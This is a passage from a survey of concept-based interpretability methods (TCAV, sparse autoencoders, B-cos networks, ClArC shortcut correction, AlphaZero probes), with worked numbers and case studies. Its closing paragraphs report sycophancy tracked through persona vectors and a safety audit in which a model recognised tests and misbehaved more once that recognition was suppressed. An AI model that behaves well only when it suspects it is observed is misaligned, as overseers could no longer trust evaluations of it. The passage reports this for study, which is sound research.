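Classifiers allow a simpler measure, the share of inputs whose predicted class stays the same. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues, 2025) applied it to seven language models adapted to four tasks, with 20 concepts for each combination. Independent component analysis, which looks for directions whose amounts vary independently, preserved 94–99.8% of predictions, but removing one of its concepts changed only 2–4%. The HI-Concept method preserved 98–99.7%, and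 removing one of its concepts changed 7–34%.

The difference arises partly because HI-Concept's training rewards concepts for having an effect. Still, the comparison shows that two sets of concepts can both preserve almost all the predictions but differ greatly in how much any one concept matters. If the information is spread over 20 directions, the full set reproduces the output well, but no short list of concepts explains it.

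An SAE's error term is a − â, the part of the activation a that its reconstruction â misses. An analyst who traces a prediction back to latents can add the error term back, which keeps the model's output exactly as it was but leaves one contribution without a name. Suppose the latents contribute 3 to a logit of 5 and the error term contributes 2. The named latents then account for 60% of the logit. If the analyst leaves the error term out, the latents give a complete account of a logit of 3 instead of the model's actual 5.

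Like the unexplained share in ICON, the error term can contain concepts that influence the output, including the rare ones that SAEs tend to miss. An auditor should therefore report the error term's contribution to the prediction under study, since it may be large in an unusual case even when the average over ordinary text is small.

### Networks whose concept contributions add up

One way to remove the remainder is to make the network depend only on the concepts. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) inserts an SAE into an image classifier and passes only the SAE's reconstruction to the later layers. Whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct does not affect the output, so losing that information lowers accuracy instead of leaving an unexplained term.

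The classifier has to use a special type of layer called B-cos. An ordinary layer adds constants, which belong to no concept in particular. A B-cos layer has none. It computes the dot product of the input x with a weight vector w of length 1, then multiplies the result by a power of the cosine of the angle between them:

output = (w · x) × |cos(w, x)|^(B−1)

With B = 2, w = (1, 0) and x = (3, 4), the dot product is 3 and the cosine is 0.6, so the output is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. For this input, the layer acts like an ordinary weighted sum with weights (0.6, 0). A stack of such layers is also equivalent to one weighted sum for any given input. The same is true of the SAE after Parchami-Araghi and colleagues remove its constants. Each logit is therefore exactly the sum of the latents' contributions, even when the SAE is in an early layer. For one picture of a school bus, an early latent for yellow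 contributed 4.3% of the "school bus" logit.

The effect of removing a concept can still differ from its contribution. Suppose the input (3, 4) consists of 3 units of one concept along (1, 0) and 4 units of another along (0, 1). Their contributions are 1.8 and 0. Removing the second concept changes the input to (3, 0), which raises the cosine to 1 and the output by 1.2, from 1.8 to 3. The contributions add up exactly to the output because they are calculated with the weights for this particular input, and removing a concept changes those weights.

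The contributions were a good guide to which concepts matter. When Parchami-Araghi and colleagues deleted concepts in order of contribution, the logit and accuracy fell faster than when they ranked concepts by gradients or Sobol indices. In one early layer, accuracy fell sharply after they deleted just a few concepts, because a small set of latents contributed to every decision. The contributions remained the best guide when the researchers protected those latents from deletion.

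Inserting the SAE lowered the B-cos networks' accuracy on ImageNet by less than 3%. Allowing more active latents raises accuracy but makes the explanation longer. Some training runs produced latents that never respond, or latents that respond to more than 60% of activations and so reveal little about any one picture. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues suspect that removing the constants encourages these frequently active latents, because some latents then have to represent the average activation.

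The larger limitation is that FaCT explains only networks built this way. To use it on an existing classifier, an auditor would have to build a replacement, and the explanations would describe that replacement, which may rely on different concepts even if it is just as accurate.

In networks with this design, exact sums make mistakes easier to analyse. One FaCT network labelled a picture of basketball as volleyball. Latents for balls, jerseys and limbs contributed to both the basketball and volleyball logits, while others contributed to only one. The gap between the two logits is the sum of the differences between each latent's contributions to them, so a jersey latent that adds the same amount to both cannot explain why the volleyball logit was higher.

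## What studies of real models have found

Most people would believe that a classifier uses red to recognise fire engines even without a TCAV score, because they know fire engines are red. A surprising result needs evidence besides the direction itself, because nobody has built a known answer into a real model to check it against. Some studies got this evidence by asking an expert, while others retrained the model or tested a prediction about its behaviour.

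### Photographs and eye scans

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to two widely used image classifiers, GoogLeNet and Inception V3. "Red" scored high for fire engines, "striped" for zebras and "Siberian husky" for dogsleds. For "dumbbell", "arms" scored higher than the other concepts they tried. This agrees with an older result, in which researchers generated a picture to match what a network had learned about dumbbells, and the picture showed an arm holding the weight. The older method uses no concept pictures, so flaws in the 30 photographs used for "arms" could not have affected its result.

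TCAV also linked "female" to aprons and one racial group to ping-pong balls. Stock and Cisse had already reported the ping-pong link in 2017 by looking at examples, which makes it more credible. But a CAV computed from photographs of women can also respond to clothing or setting. Editing a picture to change only the person wearing the apron would test the apron link more directly.

In their medical case, Kim and colleagues tested a model that grades diabetic retinopathy from 0 (no disease) to 4 (most severe). Doctors grade it by looking for signs such as microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in blood vessels, and scars from laser treatment. At grade 4, the relevant signs had high TCAV scores and an irrelevant one had a low score. At grade 1, microaneurysms scored high, as they should, but so did another sign, abbreviated HMA, that is more common at grade 2. The model often graded mild cases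 as 2, and the doctor the researchers consulted said she would like to tell it to give HMA less importance at grade 1.

The doctor's reaction shows that an expert could understand the result and connect it with a known error, but the score does not explain that error. A high score at grade 1 means that a small step towards HMA raises the grade-1 logit, which by itself would make the model more likely to answer 1. To push mild cases up to 2, HMA would have to raise the grade-2 logit by more. The score can't show whether this happens, because it only counts how often the grade-1 logit rises.

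In another medical case, Nicolson and colleagues re-examined how Yan and colleagues (2023) had used CAVs in skin cancer diagnosis. The linear classifiers easily detected rulers and dark corners but could barely detect clinical features such as irregular streaks. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that the clinical CAVs were too entangled with one another for their TCAV scores to be interpretable. A dermatologist who saw only the scores would not have known this, because a TCAV score doesn't show whether its CAV is good. Checking the classifiers' accuracy and the similarities between CAVs first would have revealed the problem with little effort.

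### Brain scans

*ICON decomposition* applies its method, which divides a layer's variance among labelled concepts, to two networks that analyse brain scans. The first classifies people in UK Biobank, a health study of middle-aged and older adults, as binge drinkers or not. It was right 60.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, which might suggest that heavy drinking leaves a faint trace in the brain.

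Results from ICON suggested that the network had mostly learned to recognise sex. The share of variance due to sex grew from layer to layer, and in the final logit it was larger than that of any other concept. Binge drinking explained almost no additional variance once sex was accounted for. Linear probes also ranked sex highly, but they gave weight to binge drinking, body mass index and past addiction too, so it was unclear from the probes alone whether the network had learned a real sign of drinking.

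Rane and colleagues then retrained the network on a subsample in which sex and binge drinking were unrelated, and accuracy fell to 53.3%. Balancing the data meant discarding some scans, so part of the drop could come from having less training data. However, a simple calculation supports their reading that the network relied mainly on sex. The correlation between sex and binge drinking was about 0.23. If both groups and both sexes were equally common, someone who guessed from sex alone would be right (1 + 0.23) / 2, or about 61.5%, of the time. The original network did no better. A network with a different design also relied mainly on sex, which suggests that the shortcut came from the data.

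The second network estimates a person's age from a scan, with an average error of 2.89 years. Some researchers hope that the gap between estimated and true age reveals accelerated ageing, but that inference would be wrong if the estimate depended on the scanner or on social background. ICON attributed about 77% of the variance in the estimates to age and less than 1% to the other 30 concepts combined, leaving about 22% unexplained. The 77% adds little new information, because it largely measures how accurate the estimates are. The unexplained 22% is more of a concern, because it could include the effect of a shortcut that nobody labelled.

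Probes ranked the concepts very differently, with employment status and then sex coming after age. To find out which method was right, Rane and colleagues took the top five concepts from each, eight distinct concepts in all, and ran two further tests. In the first, they built test sets with unusual values of a concept and compared the network's error on them with its error on a matched set. They could do this for six concepts, and none changed the error significantly. The largest change was 0.069 years, or about 25 days.

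The second test asked whether the estimate still depended on a concept after allowing for age and the other seven concepts. It found small dependencies on three: the date of the scan, reaction time in a card game called snap, and how often the person drank alcohol. These were also ICON's top three, but blood pressure, which both methods had in their top five, only narrowly missed the significance threshold (p = 0.0065, against a threshold of 0.00625). Neither test supported a dependency on sex. Only the second could check employment status, and it didn't support a dependency on that either. A dependency is not necessarily a shortcut. If alcohol ages the brain, a good estimate of brain age should vary with drinking.

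### A test of spoken English

Labroo and colleagues examined two models that grade spoken English on a scale from 0 to 6. One uses the language model BERT and receives only a transcript. The other uses Whisper, a speech recognition model, and also receives the recording. They computed the CAVs using data from 1,657 speakers, labelled by first language, sex, age and level of English.

The Whisper grader held far more information about the speakers. A linear classifier identified a speaker's sex 85% of the time from the layer where the grader's final scoring step begins, compared with 57% and 52% for the two BERT layers. A difference is plausible because recordings contain pitch and accent. But the gap may be inflated, because Labroo and colleagues measured accuracy on the same speakers they used to train the classifiers. A classifier with 2,048 numbers per speaker can fit 1,657 speakers better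 than one with 20.

They measured influence on the grade by the angle between the CAV and the gradient of the grade. The table converts their results to cosine similarities, where a positive number means a step towards the concept raises the grade. The last row gives the typical size of the cosine similarity for a random direction if every speaker had the same gradient. This size is 1/√D for a layer with D numbers.

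| Concept | BERT, earlier layer (600 numbers) | BERT, later layer (20 numbers) | Whisper (2,048 numbers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English at level A2 or above | 0.19 | 0.54 | 0.17 |
| First language Dutch | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| First language Gujarati | −0.03 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| Female | 0.01 | −0.11 | −0.02 |
| Random direction | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.02 |

Labroo and colleagues conclude that the BERT grader becomes more sensitive to Dutch speakers closer to its output, while the Whisper grader stays close to neutral despite encoding more about them. But the value for Dutch is about twice the random size (last row) in all three layers, so much of the apparent increase could come from the smaller number of dimensions. The −0.11 for women is well within the random range, and its CAV could barely identify women.

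The Dutch result is also hard to call a bias. Human examiners gave Dutch speakers 0.82 points more on average than everyone else, so a CAV for "Dutch" probably partly represents good English. An auditor could instead check whether the model favours Dutch speakers over others to whom the examiners gave the same grade. Wei and colleagues (2021) ran a stronger check in an earlier study of a grader built on hand-designed measurements. They deliberately introduced a bias related to first language, and CAVs detected it.

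When Labroo and colleagues fitted the CAVs to SAE latents instead, the similarity for Dutch in the smallest BERT layer fell from 0.48 to 0.08. The SAE probably lost part of the signal, because the similarity for level A2 or above also fell, from 0.54 to 0.33, and a grader is supposed to respond to good English. If only the similarity for Dutch had fallen, the change could have been an improvement, since the SAE might have separated being Dutch from speaking good English. Labroo and colleagues suggest training an SAE to preserve the grade as well as the activations.

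### Correcting a model along a direction

If a direction represents a shortcut, a model that stops using it should do better on inputs where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Anders and colleagues built a correction method on this idea in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), called Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC), which has several versions. The paper's title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues unrelated to the sums.

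Augmentative ClArC adds the artefact to every input and retrains the later layers, so the artefact no longer helps to tell classes apart. Projective ClArC sets the amount of the direction in every activation to its average among pictures without the artefact. A later version, Right Reason ClArC, retrains the model with an extra penalty:

loss = classification loss + λ(∇h · v)²

The penalty is the square of the conceptual sensitivity that TCAV uses. Because training directly reduces this sensitivity, a low value along v afterwards doesn't show that the correction worked. That has to be tested by measuring accuracy on pictures where relying on the artefact would give the wrong answer.

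Pahde and colleagues tested Right Reason ClArC on networks that had learned planted shortcuts, either brightness in X-rays of hands or timestamps on photographs of skin lesions. They measured accuracy on clean pictures and again after adding the artefact to every picture. For ResNet-18, the results were:

| Direction | Hands: clean | Hands: with artefact | Skin: clean | Skin: with artefact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
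| No correction | 76% | 48% | 84% | 54% |
| Support vector machine | 74% | 73% | 82% | 59% |
| Logistic regression | 73% | 74% | 83% | 60% |
| Mean difference | 75% | 67% | 76% | 73% |

The mean difference corrected the timestamp shortcut far better than the classifier directions did, but it lowered accuracy on clean pictures by eight points. For the hands, logistic regression did best. In VGG16, the mean difference was better on both tasks when the artefact was present, so the evidence favours it overall, though it isn't always the best choice. Pahde and colleagues also tried to correct for sticking plasters, which occur naturally in some photographs of skin lesions. With a plaster pasted onto every picture, ResNet-18's accuracy was 79% both before and after the correction, because the network had hardly relied on plasters.

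Delzer and Bender made the task harder. Most of their training sets had only 800 pictures, and eight of those belonged to the rarest combination of class and shortcut. In one set, almost all the slides of cancerous tissue came from one hospital, and the shortcut was the recognisable tint of that hospital's slides. Delzer and Bender averaged the accuracy over all four combinations of class and shortcut, so that a network could not score well by handling only the common ones.

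Across their nine versions of the data, this accuracy averaged 65% before correction, 75% with Projective ClArC and 79% with Right Reason ClArC. Two popular methods that don't use concept directions averaged 69% and 71%. The benefit varied widely. Right Reason ClArC raised accuracy on the tissue slides from 55% to 81% in one version but did not change it in another, where it started at 75%. It raised accuracy by only about two points on each of two sets of portraits in which the shortcut for hair colour was the person's sex. Sex is visible in many features, and one direction may not capture them all.

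Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation did best, with an average of 84%. It edits pictures until the model changes its answer, uses a teacher to check whether the true class has changed, and trains the model on the edits where it hasn't. The teacher would normally be a human expert, but in this study it was a network trained on balanced data, which gave the method information that the ClArC methods didn't have.

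ClArC requires labels that mark which pictures contain the shortcut. The automatic labelling tool, which clusters a model's explanations, produced no usable labels for four of the nine versions. On microscope images of ovarian follicles, Right Reason ClArC raised accuracy from 72.5% to 79.8% with correct labels but lowered it to 68.8% with the tool's labels. Choosing the settings was also difficult because most validation sets contained only two pictures of the rarest kind.

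A successful correction is better evidence about a direction than a TCAV score, because it changes the model and improves a result that the direction was not fitted to. But retraining alone could also improve that result. Penalising a random direction in the same way would show how much of the gain depends on finding the right one.

### What a chess program knows

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing a human game, so it cannot have copied any human concepts in its activations from people. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for such concepts at every main layer and at many points during training. Some, including king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move), came from the scoring formula of Stockfish, a conventional chess program. Another 116 were simpler, such as whether a player still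 has both bishops.

"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" describes linear probes for chess concepts, trained on up to 100,000 positions from human games with a penalty that kept most of the weights at zero. Many concepts were easier to predict from AlphaZero's activations than from the board itself, and many emerged at about the same time, early in training. AlphaZero's choice of moves also changed rapidly at that point. A second training run gave very similar results.

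One control in the AlphaZero study was weak because it trained probes to predict a random number for each position, which no probe can do on new positions. Comparing the network with earlier versions of itself is more informative. Layer size and probe training stayed the same, so a rise in accuracy must come from what AlphaZero had learned.

McGrath and colleagues also predicted AlphaZero's evaluation of a position from the human concepts. Early in training, the main predictor was material, meaning which pieces each side has left. King safety and mobility became important predictors only much later. This connects the concepts with the network's output, but only as a correlation, and the researchers state that their probes cannot show causation.

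*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) tested AlphaZero in the board game Hex with both probes and behavioural tests. The behavioural tests used positions in which a player who understands a concept should choose particular moves. By the end of training, AlphaZero could use all the helpful concepts to win. It was worse at avoiding useless moves, and in 25% of the relevant tests it still played moves that could not affect the game. Probes for the concepts that identify useless moves were also less accurate. The probes and behavioural tests agreed here, but only the behavioural tests showed that AlphaZero used the concepts.

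Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, reversed the question and looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. Nobody can collect labelled examples of an unknown concept, so they used AlphaZero's own search. Before moving, it explores many continuations and prefers one of them. Let a⁺ be the activation at some depth along the preferred line and a⁻ the activation at the same depth along a worse one. They look for the vector v with the smallest sum of absolute entries such that

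v · a⁺ ≥ v · a⁻ at every depth

The idea is that AlphaZero prefers the line because it contains more of some concept. As written, every inequality would hold for v = 0, so in practice the inequalities need a margin. The method was first tested on concepts with known labels. The inequalities held in 99% of new cases for concepts about which pieces are on the board, 92% for a set of strategic themes and 76% for Stockfish's concepts. Adding more of a concept's vector to the activations also made AlphaZero's moves fit that concept better.

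They searched for new concepts in positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. Most of the resulting vectors were useless outside the position they came from, so a vector had to pass two filters to be kept.

Schut and colleagues first kept a vector only if its concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero. They chose a version that picked the same move as the final one less than 20% of the time in positions typical of the concept. They trained it to imitate the final version's moves in some of those positions and tested it on others. For comparison, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped much less. This filter removed 97.6% of the vectors.

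Second, the concept had to be new. The researchers recorded activations for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games. They kept a vector only if directions from AlphaZero's games always reconstructed it better than directions from human games did. This removed 27.1% of the remaining vectors, leaving roughly 18 of every 1,000 original vectors. The test of novelty is loose, because a grandmaster may understand an idea that rarely appears in recorded games.

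In the last check, four of the world's top grandmasters solved positions typical of the concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in such positions, and then tried new positions. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often afterwards. In one position, most players would continue an attack on the king's side by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to regroup on the other side of the board, which is the only plan that keeps its advantage.

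Schut and colleagues judged the vectors by whether another network, and then a person, could learn something from them. This didn't require naming the vectors, which avoided the problem of a label that doesn't fit. The human evidence is weaker than the evidence from the network, because there were only four players and they may have improved partly by getting used to AlphaZero's style. The comparison with random positions addresses the effect of familiarity for the network, and a second group of players who studied random positions could do the same for people.

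### Traits and test awareness in language models

In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) used mean differences to track character traits in two released language models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Their method needs only a description of the trait. For sycophancy, they had another model write pairs of opposing instructions, one asking for flattery and the other for frank answers. They then took the difference between the mean activations for the two sets of answers.

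Adding the vector made the models more sycophantic, but that result could mean the vector represents obeying an instruction to flatter. Fine-tuning the models on data that changed their character without any such instruction provided a better test. The more this training shifted the activations along a trait's vector, the more strongly the model showed that trait afterwards, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.97. Developers could therefore use the vector to detect an unwanted change. Adding the vector during fine-tuning also reduced the change, apparently because the vector already supplied some of the trait and left less for the model to learn.

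Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) describes a similar intervention in a safety audit. The model often recognised that a scenario was a test, so its good behaviour might not have carried over to real use. Researchers suppressed directions associated with this recognition, and in some tests the model misbehaved more often. This suggests that recognising a test had contributed to its good behaviour, unless the edit also weakened something else, such as the model's caution about suspicious requests.
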